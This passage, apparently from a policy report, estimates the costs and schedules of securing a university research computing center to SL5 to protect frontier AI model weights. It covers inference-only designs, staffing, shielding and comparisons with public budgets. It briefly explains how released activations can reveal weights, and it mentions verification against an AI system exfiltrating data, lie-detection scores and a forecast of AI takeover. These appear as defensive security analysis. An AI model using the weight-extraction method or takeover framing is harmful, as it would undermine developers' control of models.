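To keep people out of the hall, the center could install spare chips at the start instead of replacing chips as they fail. If 5 percent of AI chips failed each year and the center needed 1,000 working chips after four years, it would have to install about 1,230. At the earlier assumption of $30,000 per chip, the 230 spares would cost $6.9 million, about $900,000 more than replacing 50 failed chips a year. But having two people in the hall on weekdays would cost almost $2 million over the same four years, so installing the spares at the start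 could be cheaper. The center could also inspect all the chips together, since they would arrive in one delivery. Technicians would still have to enter occasionally because pumps and power supplies fail too.

### Why RAND changed its answer

When RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, it assumed that AI companies needed their models to be constantly available online. It also judged that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined state. It therefore called for more research and development on serving users from an SL5 system. The 2026 design avoids much of this problem by limiting connections, which makes the service less convenient.

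Leaving out training removes other difficulties. People who train models keep changing the code, bring in large amounts of outside data and save frequent copies of the weights. A finished model doesn't change between questions, so the operator can freeze the software around it and block all other software.

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of AI chips, independently supports this argument. It treats inference as the easiest phase to protect with software, because a model stays unchanged across millions of requests, and leaves training for future work. It also describes inference as high-risk, because companies run models on rented and shared machines in many places. A single purpose-built facility avoids most of that risk.

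RAND's two statements are compatible because the 2024 judgment was about protecting a model that a company also develops and sells access to, while the 2026 claim is about a model that is kept in one place and answers a limited number of questions.

RAND's design has a narrower security goal as well as a narrower task. It aims to keep the weights, algorithms and users' data secret and unaltered, while Thiergart and colleagues also want an SL5 system to stay available during an attack. RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but a service that tolerates long delays seems poorly suited to emergencies. An emergency version would need faster links and more backup equipment, or its users would have to run their queries in advance.

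### How much is left to design

RAND says builders can use proven technologies today, but also urges them to begin detailed design and prototyping. Data diodes and formal proofs already exist, though apparently no one has built a complete facility that combines them around a leading AI model.

In 2024, RAND said that several SL5 measures still had to be developed, but it had left out any that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. By "not possible," RAND therefore meant that the measures still needed engineering work, not a scientific discovery. The 2026 claim is most believable if "today" means that this work can start now; it does not mean that a center could buy the facility ready-made.

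Other specialists see much work ahead. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published a month before the design, reports how leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked the most important tasks in AI security. Protecting weights inside special areas of a chip while it computes ranked fourth, developing a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, and establishing formal verification of security properties ninth. The paper's authors include Nevo and other RAND researchers. One author co-founded a company that could profit from more interest in formal verification, but the outside leaders did the ranking.

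RAND's facility may not need the tamper-proof module, because its walls and one-way links provide similar protection, but it does need formal verification. Gekker and colleagues describe the goal of verification as provable mechanisms that prevent dangerous actions by an AI system, such as sending out data without permission. It would be extremely hard to prove this about a whole AI system, but much easier to prove that a small checker rejects badly formed messages. Engineers have verified small components for years.

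The AI chips are the weakest part of the argument because they are far too complex for a center to verify. The facility would have to assume that a chip might misbehave and rely on the checkers and links to contain the damage. This approach is sound, but only a prototype and a serious red-team test can show how well it works.

The first research center to build a secure inference data center would also pay for the custom design. If 20 engineers spent two years on the special components, they would cost $7.8 million at $196,000 a year each, the figure used earlier for a cleared administrator. If ten centers shared the design, each would pay $780,000. A research center with a limited budget would therefore do better to wait for a government prototype, or to host one, than to develop its own.

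### What tens of billions would buy

Nevo proposed such a prototype in 2025, as part of a national effort that he thought would take two to three years to prioritize and coordinate. He wrote that no existing facility or security plan would allow full use of a leading AI system while defending it against a state's top-priority operation. RAND's later design is consistent with this claim because it does not allow full use of the system.

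Nevo's plan for facilities has three stages. In the first, the government would study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, what construction and legal powers it would require, and who should operate it. The study would also examine whether existing government and commercial facilities are suitable for a retrofit. Those facilities would include national laboratories, but Nevo does not mention university centers.

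The Defense or Energy Department would then support small pilots that run models but do not pretrain them, pretraining being the first and largest stage of training. Staff could use the pilots to learn their jobs and test individual SL5 components. The pilots would also do sensitive work for government clients and provide emergency protection for models whose need for it became clear only after training. This pilot stage closely resembles RAND's secure inference data center, but Nevo gives no separate price for it or for the feasibility study.

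After successful pilots, the government and companies would jointly build full-scale SL5 facilities large enough for leading AI companies. Nevo says this would require "tens of billions in funding" for more than one facility, but he does not itemize the sum. The Defense Department would handle physical security and the intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence, but he does not say whether the sum includes their costs.

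Computers could account for much of the cost. At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier, a leading company's cluster of 200,000 chips would cost $10 billion, not counting shielding or guards, and two would cost $20 billion. By comparison, the research machine in the earlier examples costs $200 million.

Nevo's figure is therefore not the price of upgrading one research center, and it can't be converted to a price per facility because he doesn't say how many facilities it covers. It also isn't the added cost of security, because it appears to include facilities and computers that companies would want even without SL5. The pilots are the better comparison for a research center, but their price is still missing.

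His ownership model could give universities a role. The government would own the full-scale facilities, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as they operate the Energy Department's laboratories. A university could help run a facility without raising the money to build it. But it would have less say over who used the models, which matters if people want the university to be a neutral host.

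### What researchers could do with the model

Outside researchers may want to use the same hosted model in different ways. For example, a chemist may want to ask it questions, a computer scientist to study its internal workings, and a physician to train it further on medical cases.

| Task | RAND's inference design | Enclave in the SL5 draft | Isolated network in RAND's 2024 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
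| Ask questions | Yes, perhaps with a delay | Yes, from a terminal in a secure room | Yes, on site |
| Read internal activations | Probably not | Yes, with tested and signed code | Yes, on site |
| Fine-tune the model | No | Yes, with tested and signed code | Yes, on site |

The chemist's work fits RAND's design best. She could send 200 independent questions as text and collect the answers together. If the facility exchanged messages twice a day, a conversation of ten questions, each depending on the previous answer, would take five days. The model could not search the web or operate her laboratory equipment while it worked. The design could technically handle her questions, but RAND does not recommend the facility for general use, so an operator would have to decide to admit ordinary scientists.

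The computer scientist wants to read activations, the numbers a model computes between receiving a question and producing an answer. These take up far more space than text. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, one token produces 2 megabytes of activations, and a text of 1,000 tokens produces 2 gigabytes. Under RAND's 2024 limit of 50 gigabytes a month, the whole facility could release activations for only 25 such texts a month.

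Activations can also reveal the weights. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to produce another list, *y* = *Wx*. If both lists contain 10,000 numbers, *W* contains 100 million weights. A researcher who can see both lists gets 10,000 equations from each token, so 10,000 suitably different tokens (ten texts of 1,000 tokens each) are enough to calculate *W*. RAND warned in 2024 that popular software for interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) gives its users full access to the weights.

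It would be safer to analyze the activations inside the facility and release only the result. For example, a small program could calculate a score for each answer that indicates whether the model is likely to be lying. The designers would have to include this program before they finalized and verified the software, and every added feature makes verification harder. This method would suit a researcher who wants to apply an established test to many answers, but not one who is still looking for the right test.

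The physician's request conflicts with the facility's purpose, because fine-tuning changes the weights of a finished model. He could include a few dozen cases as examples in each question, which leaves the weights unchanged but may work less well. The tamperproof module that RAND proposed in 2024 would allow fine-tuning but restrict the settings so that a user could not work out the weights from repeated runs. Gekker and colleagues still list it as something to develop.

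A center could serve all three researchers by combining RAND's facility with a separate isolated room for fine-tuning and interpretability. The room would need its own copy of the weights, guards, vetted staff and a review of everything that left it. People would work directly with that copy, which would probably make it easier to steal, so the center could not spend less on the room's security just because the inference side was well protected.

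## A worked estimate for one research computing center

The two supercomputer conversions, the Michigan project and RAND's design start from very different positions.

| Case | In place at the start | Open research | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Iowa | A Top Secret cloud and an AI supercomputer | Not known | 26 months to authorization | Not published |
| Los Alamos, Venado | Secure building, classified network, cleared staff | Lost the machine | 7 months for the last stage | Not published |
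| University of Michigan | A partner laboratory | Gets its own hall | At least five and a half years | $1.25 billion, security not itemized |
| RAND's design | Nothing | Continues elsewhere | No schedule | Not published |

Each case depends on the government as customer, owner or tenant, or, in RAND's design, as the most likely user. None shows how much a university acting alone would pay or how long the upgrade would take. An estimate for such a university therefore has to combine unit prices from several sources and use the whole projects only to check the result.

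### The reference center

The reference center owns its site and belongs to a university that does no classified work. It has a 10,000-square-foot machine hall that draws 5 megawatts, and it needs 5,000 square feet of secure rooms for researchers. At 2 kilowatts per AI chip, the hall can run 2,500 chips. At $50,000 per chip, with everything else included, the machine costs $125 million, and the center replaces it every five years.

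The university could protect a model in three ways. It could build a small enclave in an existing building, with 250 chips in 2,000 square feet, used only to answer questions, much as RAND proposes. It could convert the whole center, which would mean every user would have to follow the SL5 rules. Or it could build a new center of the same size beside the old one and leave the old one open, provided the campus can supply another 5 megawatts.

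The low values are for a center that accredits its own rooms, vets its own staff and gets favorable prices. The high values are for one that waits for government clearances and pays the prices of a large organization. Both assume the center uses the AI chips on sale now, which do not meet the SL5 draft. "Documented" means someone has published an estimate for the item itself. "Inferred" means the figure comes from published prices or waiting times for similar work, sometimes combined with assumed salaries. "Guessed" means it rests mainly on assumptions.

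### What the center pays once

The amounts are in millions of dollars, without inflation, and cover ten years.

| Item | Enclave | Conversion | New building | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure rooms | 0.5–3.2 | 3.4–21.0 | 3.4–21.0 | Inferred |
| Radio shielding of the rooms | 0.2–1.1 | 1.6–8.0 | 1.6–8.0 | Inferred |
| Shielded racks, power filters, sealed pipes | 0.2–1.7 | 1.0–13.0 | 1.0–13.0 | Guessed |
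| Renovation of existing space | 0.6–1.8 | 1.5–10.3 | None | Inferred |
| Construction contingency | 0.2–3.1 | 0.8–20.9 | 0.6–16.8 | Guessed |
| Engineering for isolated operation | 0.8–7.8 | 1.2–8.8 | 1.2–8.8 | Guessed |
| Monitoring equipment and setup | 2.7 | 2.7–21.1 | 2.7–21.1 | Documented |
| Vetting, and pay while staff wait | 0.1–3.4 | 0.1–7.4 | 0.1–7.4 | Inferred |
| Hardware checks on two machines | 1.0–3.0 | 3.8–17.5 | 3.8–17.5 | Guessed |
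| Outside security assessments | 0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–0.6 | Documented |
| **Total** | **6.7–28.2** | **16.5–128.6** | **14.8–114.2** | |

The low price for rooms comes from the bottom of the range in Area Development, and the high price comes from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' ratios. The Corps' model has three risk ratings, which differ in how much of the construction a security team watches, from 9 percent at the lowest rating to 25 percent at the highest. The high values use the highest rating because a center that expects a top-priority state operation cannot reasonably rate its threat as low. This adds $4 million for the 15,000 square feet in the larger options.

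The estimate lists shielding separately so that skeptics can subtract it. Nobody seems to publish prices for racks that meet the stricter specification in the SL5 draft. The high values assume $50,000 for each of 100 racks, plus $800 per square foot of machine hall for filters and sealed pipes. The low values assume ordinary racks and $100 per square foot.

Hardware checks cost proportionally more for the enclave than for a full machine, because a center needs inspectors and X-ray equipment no matter how few chips it buys. The enclave's engineering budget covers the special components in RAND's design. The low estimate is possible only if ten centers share the work.

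Converting an existing building costs $1.7 million to $14 million more than protecting a new one, because the center has to renovate first. This agrees with IAPS's view that security is cheaper when builders include it from the start, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the other cost lines.

### How much to set aside for overruns

The cases give only weak evidence on cost overruns. The Corps describes its model as conceptual and tells planners to refine the figures after they finish the construction security plan and consult the accrediting official. An estimate at this stage can therefore miss costs that planners will identify only when they prepare the plan.

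The cybersecurity building at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) is one rough guide to construction overruns. According to UAH, the state legislature voted to appropriate $34.4 million, and the trustees approved a revised budget of $47.7 million, 39 percent more. The true overrun could be much smaller, because the legislature may never have intended its money to cover the whole project. The table adds 10 percent to the construction lines in the low case and 40 percent in the high case.

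A rule change could cost more than either allowance. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) warned that many, if not most, existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild to comply with the updated ICD 705. If the new building needed such a rebuild just after it opened, the center would have to pay for the rooms, shielding and hall protection a second time. This would cost $42 million in the high case, two and a half times the contingency.

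Schedules can slip too. The Michigan project's construction start moved from 2026 to late 2027. A delay like this is much more expensive after the center has hired staff, because the center has to pay guards and analysts whether or not there is a model to protect.

### What the center pays every year

These amounts are also in millions of dollars.

| Item | Enclave | Conversion or new building | Basis |
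|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and administrators | 2.1–2.7 | 2.7–6.3 | Inferred |
| Network analysts | 0.5–2.1 | 2.1–2.8 | Inferred |
| Escorts for researchers | None | 0.3–1.3 | Guessed |
| Upkeep of monitoring equipment | 0.5 | 0.5–4.1 | Documented |
| Outside red team | 0.2–1.2 | 0.2–1.2 | Inferred |
| Patching | None | 0.1–0.3 | Guessed |
| **Total** | **3.3–6.5** | **5.9–16.0** | |

For the larger options, the low estimate covers four guard posts outside the secure area and one pair of administrators on weekdays. The high estimate covers four posts with two people each, around the clock, plus four threat hunters. Both estimates include two analysts watching the network at all hours, because Thiergart and colleagues do not allow anyone to be alone in a Red Zone and the low estimate has no administrator there at night.

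The enclave needs fewer staff because its users accept delays. In the low case, it has three guard posts and processes questions only on weekdays, when two analysts and two administrators are present. At other times the staff shut off access to the weights. Researchers send their questions in through one-way links, so they don't need escorts. The software doesn't change, so there is no regular patching to pay for.

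The escort line is based on 200 to 800 researchers each spending two hours a week at a secure terminal. The upkeep line may count some of the analysts' pay twice.

### The ten-year total

The security premium is the one-off costs plus ten years of running costs. It excludes other costs to the university, such as lost computing time and, for a new center, the ordinary building and the machines.

| $ millions over ten years | Enclave | Conversion | New building |
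|---|---|---|---|
| Security premium | 40–93 | 76–289 | 74–274 |
| Lost computing time | 0–2 | 25–250 | 0–17 |
| Ordinary building | None | None | 49–60 |
| Additional machines | 25 | None | 250 |
| **Total added cost** | **65–120** | **101–539** | **373–601** |

The low price of the building comes from a project now under construction. Virginia Tech (2026) reports that Virginia committed $43.3 million, on top of $6 million in seed funding, to a data center at Jefferson Lab, a national physics laboratory. The building will have about 30,000 square feet, with a third for the data hall and another third for infrastructure equipment. This is close to the area the reference center would need. The high price is the same area multiplied by the cost per square foot of Michigan's academic building.

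The estimate includes the value of lost computing time, although this is not a cash expense. A $125 million machine that lasts five years provides $25 million worth of computing a year. In the low case for a conversion, the hall closes for a year and the same scientists then return under the new rules. In the high case, none of them can use the protected machine, as happened to scientists without clearances at Los Alamos, and the university loses ten years of open computing. The small amounts for the other two options cover the eight months that a finished machine stands idle while the government authorizes it.

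Conversion therefore looks cheap only if the university accepts the loss. Buying replacement machines for its open users would cost another $250 million, and the university would still need a hall to put them in. It might as well leave the old center alone and build a new one. The new building would use another 5 megawatts, which the table leaves out and which would cost about $3.5 million a year at full load and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

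The enclave has the lowest total cost but the highest cost per chip. Its premium is about $160,000 to $370,000 for each of its 250 chips, compared with $30,000 to $115,000 in a converted center. Security costs 1.6 to 3.7 times as much as the machines it protects, mostly because a guard post costs the same for 250 chips as for 2,500. An enclave makes sense if the university wants to host one model for a limited number of questions, but it would be a poor way to provide large amounts of computing.

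### Which assumptions matter most

For a conversion, nothing moves the total as much as the fate of open research.

| Change in assumption, for a conversion | Effect over ten years |
|---|---|
| Open users lose ten years of computing instead of one | $225 million |
| The security team has RAND's 100 people instead of 14.5 | $168 million |
| Monitoring costs as much as at a large organization, not a small one | $55 million |
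| Four two-person posts replace outside guards and weekday administrators | $36 million |
| The center leaves out all shielding, filters and special racks | Saves up to $29 million |

The security premium depends most on the size of the security team. A team of about 100 people, RAND's benchmark, would raise the top of the range for a conversion from $289 million to about $457 million. The cost tables exclude this team because RAND intended its benchmark for AI companies, but if it also applies to a university, the larger number is the better estimate.

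Shielding affects the total cost less than one would expect from the debate over it. Leaving out the shielding, as skeptics favor, would save the center at most $29 million, including contingency, or about a tenth of the high estimate of the premium.

Yearly costs make up 78 percent of the low premium for a conversion and 55 percent of the high one. A grant that paid only for construction would leave the university to find $6 million to $16 million every year. Much of the premium also rests on the weakest evidence, since budget lines with a published estimate account for only 11 percent of the low premium and 22 percent of the high one.

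### Do the whole projects agree?

Constructing the new building would cost $56 million to $119 million, including protection and contingency. Michigan's construction budget is $2,707 per square foot, or $81 million for 30,000 square feet, which is near the middle of that range. Scaling Michigan's budget by power instead gives only $39 million for 5 megawatts. Floor area is probably the better guide for a small building, because the Michigan center has far more power per square foot and large sites usually cost less per megawatt.

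A $65 million building at the University of Maryland (2026) will house a quantum institute started by the university's research center for intelligence and security. Its price falls within the estimated range, but the building has a different purpose and may have few secure rooms, so the comparison supports only the estimate's order of magnitude.

None of these projects provides figures for checking the estimated yearly costs, which are the larger part of the premium in most cases. The Michigan partners have not settled who will pay the guards, and neither Microsoft nor Los Alamos has published what it spends on staff.

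### How long each option takes

The steps in the next table must be done in order, so their combined length determines the opening date. Durations are in months and apply to a center that accredits its own rooms.

| Step | Enclave | Conversion | New building | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6–12 | 6–12 | 9–12 | Guessed |
| Construction | 6–12 | 12–18 | 18–24 | Guessed |
| Installing and checking the machine | 2–4 | 3–6 | 3–6 | Guessed |
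| Red-team test, repairs and self-accreditation | 4–6 | 4–6 | 4–6 | Inferred |
| **Total** | **18–34** | **25–42** | **34–48** | |

Adamo Security says that even the smallest SCIF project very rarely gets from bidding to move-in within six months. Six months is thus a minimum for a single room without a supercomputer, which suggests that the 18-month estimate for the fastest enclave is ambitious but possible.

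Several other steps can run at the same time, if the center starts them early enough:

- Hiring and clearing staff takes about 11 months, less than design and construction in every option.
- Soundproof doors and power filters can take up to a year to arrive, according to Bryan Construction. The fastest enclave would have to order them in its first weeks. A center that accredits its own rooms can do so without waiting for an official to approve the design.
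- The special components for the enclave might take 12 to 24 months to develop. Design and construction take equally long, so a delay in either would postpone the opening.
- Buying the machine could take three years, as it did for Mission at Los Alamos. That fits the slowest conversion, which has a working machine after 36 months. The fastest has one after 21, so it would need a standard product and a quick purchase.

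A center that wants government approval replaces the last step with accreditation and authorization, which take much longer. Accrediting the rooms takes 12 to 18 months, or up to 36 if the backlog that Area Development warned about appears. Authorizing the computer takes another eight months if Microsoft's experience is typical. The red team can work during the wait. The opening dates below assume that work starts in January 2027.

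| | Own accreditation | Government accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | July 2028 to November 2029 | November 2029 to January 2033 |
| Conversion | February 2029 to July 2030 | June 2030 to September 2033 |
| New building | November 2029 to January 2031 | March 2031 to March 2034 |

The earlier minimum for a university with government approval was 32 months. Including design and installation raises it to 41 months for a conversion. Neither figure includes the time needed to find a sponsor, and that search could fail.

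Comparisons with whole projects support the middle of the schedule better than its beginning. The University of Michigan expects to begin construction in late 2027 and start operations two to three years later, in 2030. The reference center's new building takes 25 to 36 months over the same stages. But Michigan will have spent about three and a half years on site selection and design before construction begins, while the reference center spends a year at most. Its schedule is shorter because it is based on the center's university already having a site and enough power. If the university has to look for either, the dates for a new building are several years too early.

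Microsoft took about 18 months to get its first model running in isolation, even though it already had cleared staff and a classified cloud. A university could build an enclave that quickly only if it benefited from everything Microsoft and OpenAI have learned since.

### Against the SL5 target

Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029. A self-accredited enclave would open within that window even if every step took its longest time. A conversion would meet it only if most steps went quickly, and a new building only if nearly every step took its shortest time. With government accreditation, only an enclave on the fastest schedule would open before the end of 2029, with a month to spare.

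Even a center that opened on time, in 2028 or 2029, would not fully comply if chips with the missing security features reach buyers in early 2030. It would have to run its first machine without those features, though the replacement five years later could have them.

### Against forecasts of AI progress

The task force's target may be too late. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, their November forecast from the AI Futures Project, defines this as AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

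If they are right, no option here would be ready in time. The fastest enclave would have had to start in mid-2026 to open by the end of 2027. Only a host that already had a secure building, a classified network and cleared staff could still meet that date. Los Alamos needed seven months for the last stage of moving Venado, so a similar project that began in January 2027 could finish in August, but it would lack several SL5 measures.

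The forecast uses several methods, which give different dates. Even if progress does not speed up further, extending the recent trend in AI "research taste" (roughly, the skill of choosing good experiments) gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the model's parameters. Extending AI developers' own reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the recent acceleration, gives a median of February 2027. Even mid-2028 is slightly before the enclave could open at the earliest.

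These methods are not independent. The biggest influence on the forecasters was a report by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, but would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters published quickly and said the modeling might contain errors, though they doubted these would change the conclusions.

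Their dates have moved quickly too. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, all the forecasters thought 2027 likely. The dates could shift back, and a construction project can't speed up or slow down to match them. A university should therefore choose an option that would still be useful if the forecast is wrong by several years.

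Other people's forecasts vary. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter survey of reactions to METR's report, covers the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many skeptics. A self-accredited enclave would open at least a month before the start of 2030, Patel's date, and a conversion would probably open by the end of that year.

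In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take advanced AI seriously as a transformative technology but argue that people and organizations will change more slowly than AI capabilities, which will limit how fast AI transforms society. The schedules above are a small example, since builders, inspectors and hiring offices account for most of the time.

Slow adoption is of limited help to a center that guards weights, however, because a state has reason to steal a model as soon as it exists, even if most businesses take ten years to make good use of it. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Slower progress in the models themselves would give the center more time, as would a deliberate pause, which the same forecasters recommend.

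Upgrading the center protects only the university's copy of the weights. If the company that trained the model keeps another copy at SL3, an attacker can steal that one, and the university will have spent $40 million or more without preventing the theft. The upgrade would protect the model only if the company moved its own copies to equally secure sites or gave them up.

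## Security budgets and public AI infrastructure funding compared

Averaged over ten years, the security premium for the reference center is $4.0 million to $9.3 million a year for a small enclave and $7.6 million to $28.9 million a year for a full conversion. A new building costs about as much to protect as a conversion, so the comparisons below leave it out. The premium is small compared with the price of a leading AI company's computers, but very large compared with what a university spends on security.

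### What universities spend

Universities rarely publish a separate security budget, and many research computing centers probably don't have one. EDUCAUSE, the association for university IT, keeps the main benchmark, but only members can read its *2026 Core Data Service Almanac* (2026). According to older public figures in Campus Technology's *Average Central IT Spending for 2020-2021 Was $7.7M* (2022), the median institution spent 4.2 percent of its budget on central IT, and public doctoral universities spent up to $50.5 million.

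If a large research university still spends $50.5 million on IT and puts 5 to 10 percent of it into security, it spends $2.5 million to $5.1 million a year on security for the whole campus. Suppose its research computing center also pays for two security engineers at $196,000 each, the amount assumed earlier for cleared administrators.

| Compared with | Yearly budget | Enclave | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
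| Security staff at the center | $0.4 million | 10–24 times | 19–74 times |
| Campus security, at 5% of IT | $2.5 million | 1.6–3.7 times | 3.0–11 times |
| Campus security, at 10% of IT | $5.1 million | 0.8–1.8 times | 1.5–5.7 times |
| All central IT | $50.5 million | 8–18% | 15–57% |

IT budgets have probably grown since 2021, so the true multiples may be somewhat lower. Protecting an enclave for 250 chips could still cost as much as protecting everything else on campus.

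Few universities can afford this kind of upgrade. An EDUCAUSE official told EdTech Magazine (2026) that budget limits and hiring freezes still shape how institutions prioritize security and often leave their teams reacting to problems. Introducing a winter 2025–26 survey of more than 100 higher education IT leaders, Walters, of the university network consortium Internet2, describes growing financial pressure from operating costs, staffing and uncertain funding.

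A university also has little financial reason to buy this much protection. The average data breach in education cost $3.5 million in 2024, according to EdTech Magazine. An enclave would have to prevent at least one such breach every year to pay for itself, and a conversion would have to prevent two to eight. Ransomware costs an educational institution an average of $500,000 per day of downtime, but ordinary security and good backups are a much cheaper defense against it. The harm from stolen model weights would mostly fall on people outside the university.

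### What the national laboratories spend

The best public figures come from the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds ten national laboratories and secures three other federal sites. The department's *Safeguards and Security* budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, divides the spending as follows.

| $ millions | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
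| Cybersecurity | 82.5 | 89.1 |
| Guards | 57.4 | 59.6 |
| Alarms, fences and access control | 20.7 | 21.0 |
| Personnel vetting | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| Program management | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Protection of sensitive information | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Nuclear material accounting | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| **Total** | **190.0** | **202.5** |

Based on totals in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, security accounts for 2.3 percent of the Office of Science's budget in 2026 and 2.8 percent of the 2027 request. Most of this increase in share comes from cuts to the rest of the budget, which would reduce the office's total from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion.

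The 2026 budget averages $14.6 million for each of the 13 sites. An average site has about 13 cybersecurity specialists and 42 physical security staff, who protect roughly 115 buildings and 7,200 people, including visiting researchers. A converted university center would need 34 to 57 guards, administrators and analysts for one machine hall and its secure rooms. Its premium would be between half and twice an average laboratory's security budget.

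The averages combine laboratories with very different security needs. Oak Ridge has armed officers with advanced tactical training because it holds dangerous nuclear material, and other laboratories have nothing comparable to guard. The table also leaves out the weapons laboratories, such as Los Alamos. Their parent agency, NNSA, has its own budget and would receive $32.8 billion of the $53.9 billion in the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief*.

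The laboratory figures suggest that the worked estimate of guard costs is too low. About 90 percent of the laboratories' physical security costs are for labor, which comes to $186,000 a year for each of the nearly 550 staff, compared with the $105,000 per guard assumed in the estimate. The laboratories' figure is an upper bound because it includes managers and vetting specialists, who probably earn more than guards. At that rate, the 21 guards at a converted center would cost an extra $1.7 million a year, or $17 million over ten years.

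Laboratory staff already face the kind of attacker a university would have to prepare for. The department reports that state-backed and other persistent intruders try to steal research on AI and high-performance computing. Its vetting staff process many foreign visitors, and new rules on continuous checks add thousands of cases a month. A laboratory that agreed to host model weights could share its fences and alarms with the new hall, but its staff may not have time to spare.

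### What AI companies disclose

No leading AI company appears to publish its security budget. Anthropic came closest to publishing a staffing figure. In the October 2024 version of its safety policy, it expected ASL-3, the highest security standard the policy then defined, to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees. ASL-3 was aimed mainly at attackers weaker than a top state agency.

If 5 to 10% of its staff worked on security, a company of 3,000 people would have 150 to 300 people in that role, more than the 100 or so in RAND's benchmark for SL4. But that percentage was an expectation about staffing, and it doesn't show how many people Anthropic employs on security now.

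The results of security spending are as hard to observe as the spending itself. IAPS notes that most AI companies do not have to report security incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies that spend more on security lose less to attackers.

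According to IAPS, US data center operators planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly for AI. The high estimate for a conversion, $28.9 million a year, is about 0.03 percent of $100 billion, and so an even smaller share of the planned investment.

### What governments promised and what they paid

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives US researchers and teachers access to computers, data and AI models. In January 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, or about $433 million a year. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot in January 2024, partly with donated computing time. Congress had not authorized the full version when NSF announced plans for an operations center, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

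Congress provided $30 million for NAIRR for fiscal 2026, according to a University of Colorado funding summary. That is 7 percent of the yearly amount the task force wanted. In September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years for the operations center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The money pays for coordination, a shared portal, training and user support.

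NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) would reduce the agency's other AI funding to $655 million, from $965 million in 2025. The request includes $81 million to continue building a large computing facility for science. It also supports moving NAIRR past its pilot, but the AI section doesn't give a separate amount for this. NSF also funds SECURE, a program that helps researchers recognize foreign interference but does not harden computing centers against attack.

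The Department of Energy, by contrast, is seeking more money for AI. Its *Crosscuts* tables show AI funding of $889 million in 2026 and a request for $1.97 billion in 2027. A new AI and quantum office accounts for $1.2 billion of the request, and without it AI funding would fall 13 percent from its 2026 level. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the $1.2 billion would support seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, which are part of the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI.

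The AI budget tables have no line for securing these machines. That money would come from the laboratories' security budget, which would grow by $12.5 million, an increase equal to about 1 percent of the new office's request. The increase also has to cover raises, replacement alarms and a federal reporting requirement at all 13 sites. The whole increase would cover the added yearly cost of one converted university center under the low estimate, but less than half of that cost under the high estimate.

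The 2027 figures are requests, and Congress may change them. Negotiations are still under way, and a stopgap funding law expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. In July, the White House also pledged $5 billion for AI in science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so it probably overlaps with the sums above.

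Isambard-AI, a comparable machine at the University of Bristol, cost the British government £225 million (about $300 million) and went into full operation in July 2025 with 5,448 NVIDIA chips. Its cost per chip, about $55,000, is close to the $50,000 assumed for the reference center. The ten-year premium for a conversion would equal 25 to 97 percent of Isambard-AI's price. In 2025, the government also promised up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

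The European Union's plans are larger. Its AI factories build on existing public supercomputers, and in February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A gigafactory at €4 billion to €5 billion would cost 16 to 20 times as much as the high premium for a conversion. But it would have 40 times as many chips as the reference center, so it would need more shielding, inspection and staff. The total budgets announced in Britain and the EU do not list security spending separately.

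For the US programs, the yearly premium can be compared with yearly funding. The table includes NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which supports academic research computing and made about 380 awards in 2025, according to NSF (2026).

| Program | Funding per year | Enclave | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, as proposed in 2023 | $433 million | 0.9–2.1% | 1.8–6.7% |
| NAIRR, 2026 appropriation | $30 million | 13–31% | 25–96% |
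| NSF cyberinfrastructure office, 2025 | $249 million | 1.6–3.7% | 3.1–12% |
| NSF, all AI, 2027 request | $655 million | 0.6–1.4% | 1.2–4.4% |
| Energy Department, all AI, 2027 request | $1,969 million | 0.2–0.5% | 0.4–1.5% |

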